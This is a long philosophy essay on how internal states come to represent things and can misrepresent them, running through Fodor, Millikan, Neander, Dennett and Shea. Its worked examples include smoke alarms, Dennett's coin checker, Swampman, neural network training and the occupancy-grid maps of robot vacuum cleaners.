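Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, doubts that learning sufficiently narrows down what an internal state represents. A rat learns to press a bar when a light comes on, because pressing it then delivers food. The rat's internal state indicates that the light is on, but also that a certain switch has closed and that pressing the bar will bring food. Stich cannot tell which of these the state has the function of indicating.

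Stich also describes a bird that learns to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies and cannot tell them from harmless viceroys. At one end of a region there are no viceroys, so the bird's internal state indicates monarchs. At the other end viceroys are common, so it indicates "monarch or viceroy". Viceroys gradually become more common in between, and there is no principled point at which the content changes. We could say the same of one model of smoke alarm in a series of buildings, from a warehouse where nobody cooks to a small flat where somebody fries bacon every morning.

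### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem compares a symbol's causes. In his theory the symbols are words in a "language of thought", but the idea can be tried on the alarm. Toast sets off the alarm only because it gives off particles, as fires do. If fires did not set it off, toast would not either, but fires would still set it off if engineers found a way to screen out toast. The link between toast and the signal therefore depends on the link between fire and the signal, and not the other way round. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. On his theory the signal means "fire", and the alarm is in error when toast sets it off.

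Cummins objects that the asymmetry appears only if we imagine the two links failing in different ways. Adapted from his example of mice and shrews, the possibilities are these:

| Imagined change | Do fires set off the alarm? | Does toast set off the alarm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particles no longer affect the sensor | No | No |
| Toast gives off no particles | Yes | No |
| Fires give off no particles | No | Yes |

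Fodor needs the top row to show that toast sets off the alarm only because fire does, and the middle row to show that the reverse is not true. But fires also stop setting off the alarm in the bottom row, where toast still sets it off. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against choosing the rows that suit the theory, but he thinks a theory that needs such careful choices no longer explains why the symbol means what it does.

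Fodor said that only present dispositions count, so we can't argue that fire comes first on the grounds that nobody would have invented smoke alarms if there were no fires. Even if history counted, it would not help in an example from Cummins. The children of a tribe must learn to catch mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise on shrews. A girl called Broomhilda has never seen a mouse. Nobody would have taught her to catch shrews if the tribe had not needed mice, and she would never have acquired her symbol for mice without shrews to practise on. The symbol's links to mice and to shrews depend on each other, so the theory implies that it means "mouse or shrew", although Cummins thinks it plainly means "mouse".

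The bottom row also shows that asymmetric dependence makes the problem of distance worse. If fires gave off no particles, particles from toast would still set off the alarm, but if particles had no effect on the sensor, fires would not set it off. So the link between fire and the signal depends on the link between particles and the signal. By Fodor's test, that is a reason to say the signal means "particles".

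### Millikan and what the household needs

Ruth Millikan explains a signal's meaning by what happens after it is sent. In her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger at that time and place, so the splash means that there is danger then and there.

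Millikan finds a signal's content by looking at past occasions when the consumer's response had the benefit that explains why such consumers still exist. She then asks what the signal had to correspond to for the response to have that benefit. A smoke alarm's consumers are the people in the house, and their response is to get out. Getting out protects them if there is a fire, but does them no good if the alarm was set off only by toast or a drop in the current, so the signal means that there is a fire here now.

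This also solves the problem of distance. Neither the light from a fly nor its image on the retina nourishes a frog, so on Millikan's account the signal that makes the frog flick its tongue means "frog food".

David Papineau gives a similar account of monkeys' alarm calls in *Teleosemantics*. The leopard call makes monkeys run into trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. Each call is true when the monkeys' response to it would help them survive. A smoke alarm likewise has a second signal, a chirp, which differs in meaning from the alarm because people should respond by changing the battery, not by leaving the house.

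In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan uses a smoke alarm to illustrate Dennett's design stance and distinguishes what a device is designed to do from what it actually does. A clothes dryer's circuit diagram shows how the dryer is supposed to work, which is why it is useful when the dryer breaks down. Similarly, a list of everything that has ever set off a smoke alarm doesn't tell us what the alarm is for.

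Most people who hear a smoke alarm do not run out of the house. They check whether something is burning, which is a sensible response to burnt toast as well as to a fire. One might object that, judged only by which responses are appropriate, the signal might mean "something needs checking". Millikan can reply that checking is worthwhile mainly because there is occasionally a fire, and that few people would install an alarm if it only ever detected burnt toast.

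Another objection is that the signal's content could become absurdly specific. A frog gets no benefit from eating an infected fly, so perhaps its signal means "uninfected frog food". A smoke alarm saves nobody if the fire has blocked every exit, so perhaps its signal means "fire with a clear way out". Millikan replies that the signal's producer would need the function of making signals that match such a specific condition, and that it could have this function only if it were sensitive to something that carried information about the condition. The frog's eye receives no information about whether a fly is infected, and the alarm's chamber receives none about whether the exits are clear.

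### When one alarm in 630 is right

Suppose, with figures chosen purely for illustration, that a household has one fire in 300 years, that the alarm has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, and that cooking sets off the alarm twice a year. In 300 years we should expect 0.95 correct alarms and 600 nuisance alarms. If the signal means "fire", the share of alarms that are correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 600) ≈ 0.0016

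or about one in 630.

A theory that ties content to reliability will have trouble saying that such a signal means "fire", because the signal is correct every time if it means "fire or cooking". Even if nuisance alarms happened only once in 316 years, just half the alarms would come from fires. Dretske's notion of indication is stricter still, because it requires certainty. He could count only the times when nobody is cooking, but he would then have to explain why those are the conditions that count, as with ordinary light and the red walls.

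Comparing how much the signal raises the probability of each possible cause does not single out "fire" either. With these figures, the chance of a fire is about one in 110,000 on a randomly chosen day and about one in 630 on a day when the alarm sounds, some 170 times higher, so the signal carries plenty of correlational information about fires. But it raises the probability of cooking smoky enough to set off the alarm by a slightly larger factor.

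Millikan's account requires only that the signal has been right often enough to benefit the people who respond to it, even if it is usually wrong. If each nuisance alarm takes up two minutes of the household's time, 600 of them take up twenty hours in 300 years, which is little time to lose for a warning that could save someone's life. NIST's *Performance of Home Smoke Alarms* reports that both types of alarm consistently gave people time to escape from most home fires. According to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, one of her reasons for rejecting Dretske's approach is that very cautious warning signals often occur when there is no danger.

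False alarms still matter on her view, because they can lead consumers to stop using the signal. In the Alaskan study, residents had disconnected 19 per cent of the ionisation alarms within six months, compared with 4 per cent of the photoelectric ones. If every household disconnected its alarms, the signal would no longer bring the benefits that keep it in use.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a harder case for Millikan. Perhaps nothing in the world has the colours we see, in which case our experiences of colour are always wrong, and in the same way each time. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have difficulty allowing for this. The difficulty for Millikan is that an experience that has never been right has no successes to point to, unlike a signal that is right once in 630 times.

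### Neander and what the sensor responds to

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why some philosophers resist Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures, but a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red.

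Millikan accepts the conclusion that Pietroski finds absurd, and says that a state can represent something other than its cause. This claim is easier to accept for the smoke alarm than for the kimu, because the people who respond to the alarm know what a fire is.

Karen Neander agrees with Pietroski about the kimu. In her theory, a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Natural selection can favour a response to something only if that thing affects the system. Whether a moving speck is nutritious doesn't affect the frog's visual system, so Neander holds that the frog's signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". The frog can still make a visual error, for example when brain damage causes it to snap at an experimenter's hand.

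If we reason the same way about the alarm, its signal means "particles", because the sensor responds the same way to similar particles from a fire or a toaster. An alarm set off by toast is then correct. The signal can still be wrong, for example when an insect crawls into the chamber. Lee and Pineda report that this often happened with early alarms until the standard added a test to prevent it.

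The comparison with the frog suggests that the signal represents particles, but Neander's second condition, designed to solve the problem of distance, seems to favor fire. If a system has the function of responding to both a distant thing and a nearer one, and responds to the nearer thing as a *means* of responding to the distant one, its state represents the distant thing. Engineers made the sensor respond to particles as a means of responding to fires. Fires also cause the alarm's signal, whereas the nutritional value of a fly doesn't cause the frog's.

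Peter Schulte has argued that Neander's condition gives doubtful results for smell, where the signal could likewise be about either the molecules in the nose or the thing that gave them off. He has proposed a modified version of the theory.

The choice also depends on how well the sensor can distinguish between sources of particles. According to NIST, the panel that revised the American standard wanted to require every alarm to respond well to both smouldering and flaming fires. It added the hamburger test because it worried that this requirement would make alarms too sensitive. Alarms therefore have to sound for burning foam but stay silent for a certain amount of hamburger smoke. If manufacturers build a sensor that responds to fires and ignores all cooking, Neander will have no reason to prefer "particles" and will give the same answer as Millikan.

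## The coin checker that moved to Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a device that gets a new job without any change to its parts. The device is the coin checker in an American soft-drink machine, designed to accept US quarters and reject everything else. When someone inserts a quarter, the checker goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine takes the money.

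The checker sometimes rejects a good quarter, and certain metal slugs, which Dennett calls objects of kind K, put it into state Q as dependably as quarters do. Someone who knew enough about the sensor could predict these errors from the laws of physics. If such slugs became common, the owners would pay for a better sensor, but while the slugs are rare, it is cheaper to put up with them.

Now someone ships the checker to Panama, where people use the quarter-balboa. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins differ in design and lettering but have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal, so standard vending machines cannot distinguish them. The checker therefore goes into the same physical state for the same objects as before, but different acceptances now count as errors.

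| Object inserted | Physical state | Acceptance in the US | Acceptance in Panama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US quarter | Q | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | Error | Correct |
| Slug of kind K | Q | Error | Error |

Taking the checker apart would not show which of the last two columns applies, because a checker that the Panamanian government had ordered for its own coins could be physically identical. So what makes one outcome correct?

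For Dennett, what the checker's state means depends on the job someone selected the checker to do. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then it is right the first time it accepts one. If it reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing, though later ones will count as detecting quarter-balboas once somebody notices its usefulness and puts it to work. Dennett also imagines that the checker has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 when it leaves the United States. Even if the new owners forget to reset this record of its past, he does not consider the first quarter-balboa a case of mistaken identity, because they chose the checker to detect quarter-balboas.

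### Derived and original intentionality

Dennett suggested discussing a coin checker as a simple case of misrepresentation. Jerry Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because artefacts, like words and signposts, have only derived intentionality. John Searle and Fred Dretske agreed with Fodor. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which applies Searle's ideas to language models, contrasts derived intentionality with intrinsic or original intentionality, which belongs to the system itself and does not depend on anyone's interpretation. On Fodor's view, people decide what state Q means, so it is no surprise that they can change it.

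Dennett uses other artefacts to explain the appeal of this view. An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for people to use. It would still be a tool if we put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions. A chess program has states about positions on the board and the goal of beating its opponent, but it has that goal only because we gave it one. Dennett calls this a persuasive theme rather than an argument.

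There is an argument that some states must have original intentionality, a meaning that no interpreter gave them. Shea points out that the word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats. If those thoughts needed an interpreter too, the interpreter's thoughts would need another, and so on without end. This argument doesn't rule out machines having such states. Searle argues that intentionality in people and animals is a product of causal features of the brain, and that no machine could have it just by running a program.

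Dennett agrees with his opponents about the coin checker, but they disagree about people. In one thought experiment, someone takes a man named Jones to a planet whose "schmorses" look so much like horses that only a trained biologist with special apparatus could tell them apart. When Jones sees a schmorse, he may wrongly believe it is a horse or rightly believe it is a schmorse. Fodor, Searle and Dretske think there is a fact about what Jones really believes, whether or not anyone can find it out. Dennett thinks Jones is like the coin checker, and that if two interpretations fit him equally well, nothing further makes one of them true.

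Dennett gives a similar example about language. A tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, and nothing they have said or done favours either meaning. Dennett concludes that the word is indeterminate between the two.

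### A robot to guard a sleeper

Dennett's main argument that our own intentionality is derived begins with someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and energy for over four hundred years. A fixed installation could not move if somebody decided to build a freeway there, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot.

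Nobody will be awake to steer the robot. It must find its own energy, notice danger, make plans and learn from its errors. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also have to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It will set goals its designer never considered, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

Anyone who holds that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say the same of this robot, however well it plans and talks. But Dennett thinks people are in the same position as the robot. Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve their genes. People can pursue aims that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot can pursue aims that do nothing for the sleeper. If the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, then ours is derived for the same reason.

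Unlike the sleeper, who meant the robot to do something, genes cannot mean anything. Dennett accepts that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight, but he replies that selection can still favour a trait for one of its effects and not another. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm, and this was true before anyone could represent the reason. Dennett says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

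This stretches the word "derived". State Q's meaning depends on what people want from the checker. Our thoughts may owe their meaning to evolution without depending on anyone's wishes. Searle and Fodor could say that this independence is all they meant by original intentionality, but that would weaken their case against the robot, because after three hundred years its designer is asleep and no user is giving its states a meaning. The designer's old intentions may still matter, but by then the robot will have learned a great deal that the designer did not foresee.

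In a letter to Dennett, Dretske conceded that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have it when it was first made. The functions its engineers planned would be merely assigned, while those it acquired by learning would be its own.

Dennett, partly following Fodor, makes two objections. The first is that Dretske needs a point at which learning stops and a state's meaning becomes fixed, so that later misfires count as errors. Fodor questioned whether learning has such a clear end. The second is that if trial and error within a lifetime can give a state a function, so can trial and error over many generations. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest. It has not learned to do this and surely does not know why it does it, but the behaviour has a purpose. Dretske could grant the purpose but deny that the cuckoo has a belief,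 since he thought no beliefs are innate.

A drawback of Dennett's own position is that where the evidence supports two functions equally well, there is no fact about which is the real one, because natural selection has no intentions that could decide between them. The same then goes for what our thoughts mean. Even for artefacts, he doesn't think the designer's word settles the function, since someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is also a superb paperweight.

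### Whether meaning needs consciousness

Many people find it hard to believe that their own thoughts could be indeterminate. Consciousness-first theories hold that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, fixes the meaning of a thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives the example of a visual experience of a red cube. On these theories, having that experience is enough to represent a red cube, and no user or evolutionary history is needed.

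The strongest version of the theory counts only conscious states as intentional. A more popular version also counts unconscious states if they get their intentionality at least partly from conscious ones. Someone can believe that grass is green, for example, while thinking about something else. Searle, for instance, takes such unconscious beliefs to be dispositions to have conscious thoughts. On either version, the coin checker has no intentionality of its own, assuming it is not conscious.

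The best argument for such theories starts from the indeterminacy that Dennett accepts. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. Arguably, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth couldn't tell which of the two someone was thinking about. Arithmetic raises the same problem. Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.

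| Sum | Answer if the sign means plus | Answer if it means quus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 and 30 | 90 | 5 |

Someone who has only added smaller numbers has given answers that are correct for both plus and quus. If the person then answered 90 when asked to add 60 and 30, that would rule out this version of quus, but people can do only finitely many sums, and another version could differ from plus on sums they never do. Yet it seems plain that we mean plus rather than quus, and that we think about rabbits rather than rabbit parts. The argument is that if the physical facts cannot account for this, consciousness must, because thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of rabbit parts.

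The argument leads to dualism, which many of its users don't want. If the physical facts taken together leave meaning open and consciousness settles it, then consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Anyone with good reason to think that the mind is physical will therefore reject one of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Adam Pautz, who favours a consciousness-first theory, objects to the argument for related reasons.

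Philosophers also disagree about whether such abstract thoughts have a distinctive feel. The marsh tribe knows no chemistry, and it is hard to imagine a feeling that would make "glug" mean methane rather than gaseous hydrocarbon. A defender could accept that "glug" has an indeterminate meaning and insist only that "rabbit" has a determinate one. But if "glug" still means something, indeterminacy alone cannot show that the coin checker's states mean nothing.

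The philosopher David Pitt reports that Fodor called a commitment to an essential link between intentionality, or aboutness, and conscious experience "intellectual suicide". Fodor's objection was about method, because he hoped to explain intentionality in natural terms and nobody has adequately explained consciousness in those terms.

### A robot that misses its charger

If consciousness is not required, a machine might acquire a standard of correctness without anyone's say-so. Shea describes a very simple robot for which this seems possible. It moves along a line and has a register *t*, which holds a target, and a register *r*, which goes up and down with the robot's position. It subtracts one from the other:

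δ = *t* − *r*

The result controls the wheels. The robot goes forward if δ is positive, backward if it is negative, and stops if it is zero.

Suppose a charger is at position 10 and *t* is 10. The robot will reach the charger from anywhere on the line and return if someone pushes it away. Now suppose the position sensor develops a fault and reads 3 too high.

| Actual position | δ with a working sensor | *r* with the fault | δ with the fault | Movement with the fault |
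| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Forward |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | Forward |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 0 | 13 | −3 | Back |

The robot stops at 7 and misses its charger. Even if someone carried it to the charger, it would back away. In Shea's terms, *r* misrepresents the robot as being at 10, and δ misrepresents it as having no distance left to travel. The target register, *t*, is correct, since the charger is at 10. If the sensor had worked and *t* had changed to 7, the robot would have stopped in the same place, but the error would have been in *t*.

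These descriptions assume that reaching position 10 is success, but nothing in the subtraction makes it so. The faulty robot reaches 7 as reliably as it once reached 10, so one could call it a perfectly good machine for reaching 7.

Shea's solution is what he calls a task function. An outcome is a task function of a system only if the system produces it robustly, meaning in a range of circumstances and despite some interference. The outcome must also have the right sort of history. Natural selection may have favoured systems that produce it, the system may have learned to produce it through feedback, or producing it may have helped an organism survive. Shea also counts outcomes that someone designed the system to produce.

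The coin checker's function, like any design function, depends on what the designer had in mind, so Shea sets design functions aside when he explains where underived content comes from. A design function also need not benefit the machine, as with Shea's example of a robot designed to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up.

Learning can give the robot a function no designer intended. Suppose *t* changes at random from time to time, until the robot happens to recharge, which fixes *t* at its current value. The register might hold 4, then 13, then 10, where the robot finds the charger. From then on it heads for 10 because going there recharged it. Reaching 10 is now a task function, and stopping at 7 is a failure regardless of what any user thinks. Shea says a robot that can't learn could also acquire this function by recharging at 10 and so keeping itself going. But his formal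 definition allows functions to come from survival only in organisms, so the learning robot is the better example.

Dennett could object that an engineer built the mechanism that fixes the register, so the standard is derived after all. But the engineer didn't have to know where the charger would be. Similarly, evolution gave rats the ability to learn without determining what a particular rat would learn about a particular maze.

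### The accidental copy and Swampman

Shea then imagines that an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop and accidentally assembles a copy of the robot, which also heads for position 10. Suppose that a random event now changes its target to 7. We could say that the copy has started to fail at reaching 10 or that it is succeeding at a new task. Shea holds that nothing decides between these descriptions, because nobody designed the copy, it has learned nothing, and going to 10 has never kept it running. So it cannot yet make an error. But if the copy has time to recharge at 10 before its target changes, its visits to the charger help explain why it is still moving around and still disposed to go there, so stopping at 7 after the change is a failure.

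Shea rejects basing functions on future benefits such as recharging, even though missing the charger would be bad for the copy from the first minute, since its battery will run down. Almost any behaviour would help a system to survive in some circumstances, if only through a series of lucky accidents. Future benefits also cannot explain why the robot goes to 10 now, whereas past benefits can.

Shea admits that the earthquake story by itself only appeals to intuition. His further reason is that representations normally figure in two explanations. The registers explain *how* the robot reaches the charger, and the history of recharging explains *why* it has registers that take it there. The newly assembled copy has the mechanism but not the history. He says the same about two macaques that lightning creates in a swamp. One grasps the grapes it sees, while the other always grasps 15 degrees to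 the right of them. At first neither is getting anything right or wrong. This is hard to accept about the second monkey, which will go hungry, and Shea says that he has to "bite the bullet". After a while, the first monkey's reaching has fed it and feedback has reinforced the movement, so there is now something for it to get right.

The swamp comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning reduces Davidson's body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. In a 1987 passage quoted in Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (2014), Davidson denied that the replica could recognize his friends or have any thoughts, because it had never encountered anything before.

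Many other philosophers find this absurd and treat Swampman as an objection to every theory that bases content on history. Consciousness-first theories avoid the objection if Swampman is conscious, since his experiences would then be about things from the start.

Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with an example about a car. As *Teleosemantics and Swampman* retells it, a whirlwind assembles an exact duplicate of Dretske's Toyota. The needle on its fuel gauge moves with the fuel level, but Dretske held that the gauge does not represent the level because it has no function. This is easy to accept about a car because an ordinary fuel gauge gets its meaning from the manufacturer, but Swampman's thoughts, if he has any, are not supposed to need a manufacturer to have meaning.

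*Teleosemantics and Swampman* has a stronger argument, based on error. When Davidson mistakes an elm for a beech, he is wrong because he is applying to an elm a brain structure that was shaped by encounters with beeches. No tree has shaped Swampman's brain. He gets around Davidson's house so well that we can say, for practical purposes, that he has an accurate model of it. But the only reason to say that he has an accurate model of this world, rather than a wildly inaccurate model of another, is that he happens to live in this one.

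Swampman is imaginary, and David Papineau dismisses him for that reason. An imaginary liquid that resembles water does not refute the claim that water is H₂O, and Papineau thinks that an imaginary creature likewise does not refute a theory of representation. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, answers with a creature that must once have existed. At some point in evolution, a mutation gave an animal a new internal state that was triggered by something around her and made her act in a way that helped her survive. Her offspring inherited it. Their state has a short history of selection and so can represent, but hers has none, although she behaves exactly as they do.

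This is awkward for a theory on which functions come only from selection over generations. It is less of a problem for Shea's theory, because the animal's state can acquire a function within her own lifetime. Once it has saved her a few times, it is part of the reason she is still alive. Shea would still have to deny that the state represents anything the first time it occurs, but this seems easier to accept than denying it for her whole life.

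### Whether training supplies a function

An artificial neural network learns by adjusting numbers called weights. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training gives the weights functions, much as natural selection gives functions to an animal's parts.

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If *w* is 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The training procedure calculates that a higher weight would reduce the error and raises *w* to, say, 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3, where the error is zero. Engineers call this measure of error the loss, and Goldstein and Levinstein say the function of a set of weights is its role in minimising the loss.

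They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training changes each weight in the direction of lower loss. They think this makes no difference, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. The example supports them, because a random process could also have produced the weight of 1.8 by trying 0.5, 1.4 and 1.8 and keeping the best. Either way, the network would have that weight because of its effect on the error, which is the kind of explanation Shea's account of learned functions requires.

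*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's account to language models. On this account, an outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the system's disposition to produce it. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text. Some are then fine-tuned using a separate network, the reward model, which scores their responses. A response that the reward model would score highly may not be the most likely continuation of the text, so a model may end up with more than one standard of success, though this leaves open what its internal states are about.

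Although people choose the loss and the training data, an engineer's intentions and a network's training can set conflicting standards. Suppose an American engineer trains a network to accept US quarters, but the training data include thousands of quarter-balboas labeled "quarter". The network learns to accept both. Accepting a quarter-balboa is an error by the engineer's intentions but a success by the network's training history, because accepting such coins reduced the loss.

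Shea's theory allows for this, since it lets a system have conflicting functions. In his example, a rat learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres. This learning gives the rat a new function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival. The coin network likewise has a standard that its engineer did not intend and may never discover. It is therefore more independent than the coin checker ever was, though people still supplied the procedure and the labels.

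Training even gives Dretske the clear end to the learning period that Fodor asked for. If engineers stop adjusting the weights before they deploy the network, the period ends at a definite moment, though fine-tuning would start it again.

A neural network would be like Swampman if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network. It would give the same outputs as the trained network, but it would have no functions until someone put it to use or it learned something. Landau and Keren don't think Swampman rules out representation in actual models, since Shea allows functions to come from learning and design. They also want researchers to identify which of a model's internal states carry content, and to show how those states affect its processing and contribute to success and failure. In Shea's robot we can point to *r* and δ, but we can't infer from a network's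 low loss which of its states, if any, play a similar part.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) doubts that any of this explains how a system first comes to represent. Wu argues that theories such as Dretske's start with a system already organised to use its states as representations. Wu also requires a misrepresentation to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely a mismatch that an observer notices.

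Shea's learning robot partly meets this requirement. While it is still learning, its target keeps changing until it recharges, so whether it has found the charger affects what it does next. But once the coin network's training ends, accepting a slug doesn't change its weights, so it will accept the next slug too. It may then meet Wu's standard no better than the coin checker does. Shea does not require a system to detect its own errors, so for him accepting the slug is still a mistake if the network learned to reject slugs.

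## The robot vacuum cleaner's map of a home

Once trained, the coin network has no way to detect that it has accepted a slug. Some robot vacuum cleaners can detect some of their mistakes because they store a map of the home and keep comparing it with their sensor readings.

Early robot vacuum cleaners had no map. The first Roomba, which iRobot began selling in 2002, drove in spirals, followed walls and crossed the room in straight lines. When its bumper hit something, it changed direction. It went over some patches several times and missed others, but if it ran for long enough it covered most of a room. A cleaner with a map can work through a room in rows, move on to the next room and come back later for a patch it missed.

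### How the robot makes its map

Many of these cleaners have a small turret on top, where a laser spins several times a second and measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. One range reading might be 2 metres at 30 degrees to the left.

The robot's program divides the floor into a grid of squares, each perhaps 5 centimetres across, and stores the probability that each one is occupied. Roboticists call this an occupancy grid. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes developed the idea in the 1980s for robots that used sonar. A distance reading of 2 metres is evidence that there is a surface in the square 2 metres away in the direction the sensor was pointing. It is also evidence that the several dozen squares in between are empty, since the beam passed through them.

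The program has to estimate where the robot is before it can assign a reading to a square. It can do this by counting wheel turns, but wheels slip on carpet and the errors add up. It could correct the estimate by checking the robot's surroundings against the map, but it needs the estimate to make the map. Roboticists have worked on this problem since the 1990s under the name "simultaneous localisation and mapping", or SLAM.

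*Simultaneous Localization and Active Phenomenon Inference (SLAPI)* (Georgeon, Vidal and colleagues, 2022) describes a small robot that faces a simpler version of the problem. It circles an object and records where echoes come from. Its movements can be off by about 20 per cent, so a new echo often seems to come from a slightly different place than an earlier echo off the same surface. The program has to determine how much of the mismatch comes from error in the robot's estimated position and how much from error in the recorded outline. It uses a confidence score between 0 and 1, which rises each time the robot completes a tour of the object.

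Suppose the new echo seems to come from a point 10 centimetres from the nearest recorded one. If the score is 0.2, the program shifts the robot's estimated position by 2 centimetres and uses the other 8 to change the outline. If the score is 0.9, it shifts the position by 9 centimetres and barely changes the outline. A robot vacuum cleaner's program also has to decide how much of a mismatch comes from the estimated position and how much from the map, but it does this for a whole home, usually by looking for the positions and walls that together best fit all the readings.

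### How a wall that isn't there gets onto the map

The program gives a square a probability of 0.5 when it has no information about it. Suppose that a hit, taken alone, would make the probability 0.7, and that a clear reading would make it 0.4. To combine several readings, the program converts each probability *p* into a number called its log-odds:

L = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Each square starts with log-odds of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Each hit adds 0.85 and each clear reading subtracts 0.41. The program converts the total back into a probability.

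| Readings of the square | Log-odds | Probability that it is occupied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 hit | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 hits | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 3 hits | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 3 hits, then 3 clear | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 3 hits, then 6 clear | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 3 hits, then 7 clear | −0.30 | 0.43 |

Suppose someone stands a tall mirror in the middle of a large room. The laser beam bounces off the mirror to a real wall and returns by the same path. The scanner can't detect the bend, so it measures the whole distance as a straight line. The program records a hit in a square of open floor behind the mirror, and after three such readings the probability that the square is occupied is 0.93. If someone then takes the mirror away, the false wall stays on the map until seven clear readings bring the probability back below 0.5.

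If the laser turns five times a second and the square is in view, seven readings take less than two seconds. But if the robot has already gone back to its dock in another room, the square will stay at 0.93 until the next clean. After a hundred hits, it would take 209 clear readings to bring the square below 0.5, so programmers often cap the log-odds.

The sum also counts the three hits as independent evidence, although the same mirror produced them all, so 0.93 is too high even before anyone moves the mirror.

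The part of the program that plans routes is the consumer of the map, and it must treat each square as either blocked or free. If it treats every square above 0.5 as blocked, it will treat an empty square marked 0.93 as blocked and send the robot around a wall that isn't there. This is an error even if the 0.93 itself was not false, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

### Going to a room out of sight

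Suppose the robot is in the kitchen and its owner uses a phone to send it to the bedroom. Its sensors can't detect anything in the bedroom, so the program has to find a route on the map. One method is to start from a square in the bedroom and label the free squares next to it 1, the free squares next to those 2, and so on until the numbers reach the robot's own square. The robot then moves to a square with a lower number at every step. If its square is numbered 160 and each step is 5 centimetres, it has 8 metres to go.

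When its battery runs low, the robot can use the same method to return to its dock. Early cleaners that had a dock wandered until they came within range of its infrared signal.

The owner can also make a keep-out zone by drawing a rectangle on the map, for example around the dog's bowl. The planner treats the squares inside it as blocked even if the laser has found them empty. A keep-out zone is an instruction rather than a description of the home, so it can't be false. But it can end up in the wrong place if the program later shifts or rotates the map underneath it.

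### A correspondence that the system uses

The grid resembles the home in a particular way. If two squares are next to each other in the grid, the two patches of floor that they stand for are next to each other in the home. Shea defines such a structural correspondence by the condition

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here the *v*s are the squares in the grid, and *f* pairs each square with a patch of floor. V holds between two squares when they are neighbours, and H holds between two patches when they are side by side. The condition requires two squares to be neighbours exactly when their patches are side by side.

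Such correspondences are easy to find. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded in structure to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country. We can pair pebbles with places however we like, then call two pebbles "related" whenever their places are close together. But nobody could use the pebbles to find their way to Delhi. The Survey of India was a huge undertaking because it produced maps on which the easily visible distances between marks matched the distances on the ground that the colonial government cared about.

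Shea therefore adds two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the relation in the world must matter to what the system does. The correspondence helps fix content only if the system also exploits it, meaning that it helps explain how the system performs its task functions. The cleaner's map meets all these conditions. The planner counts steps between neighbouring squares, and the robot reaches the bedroom because those steps match distances across the floor.

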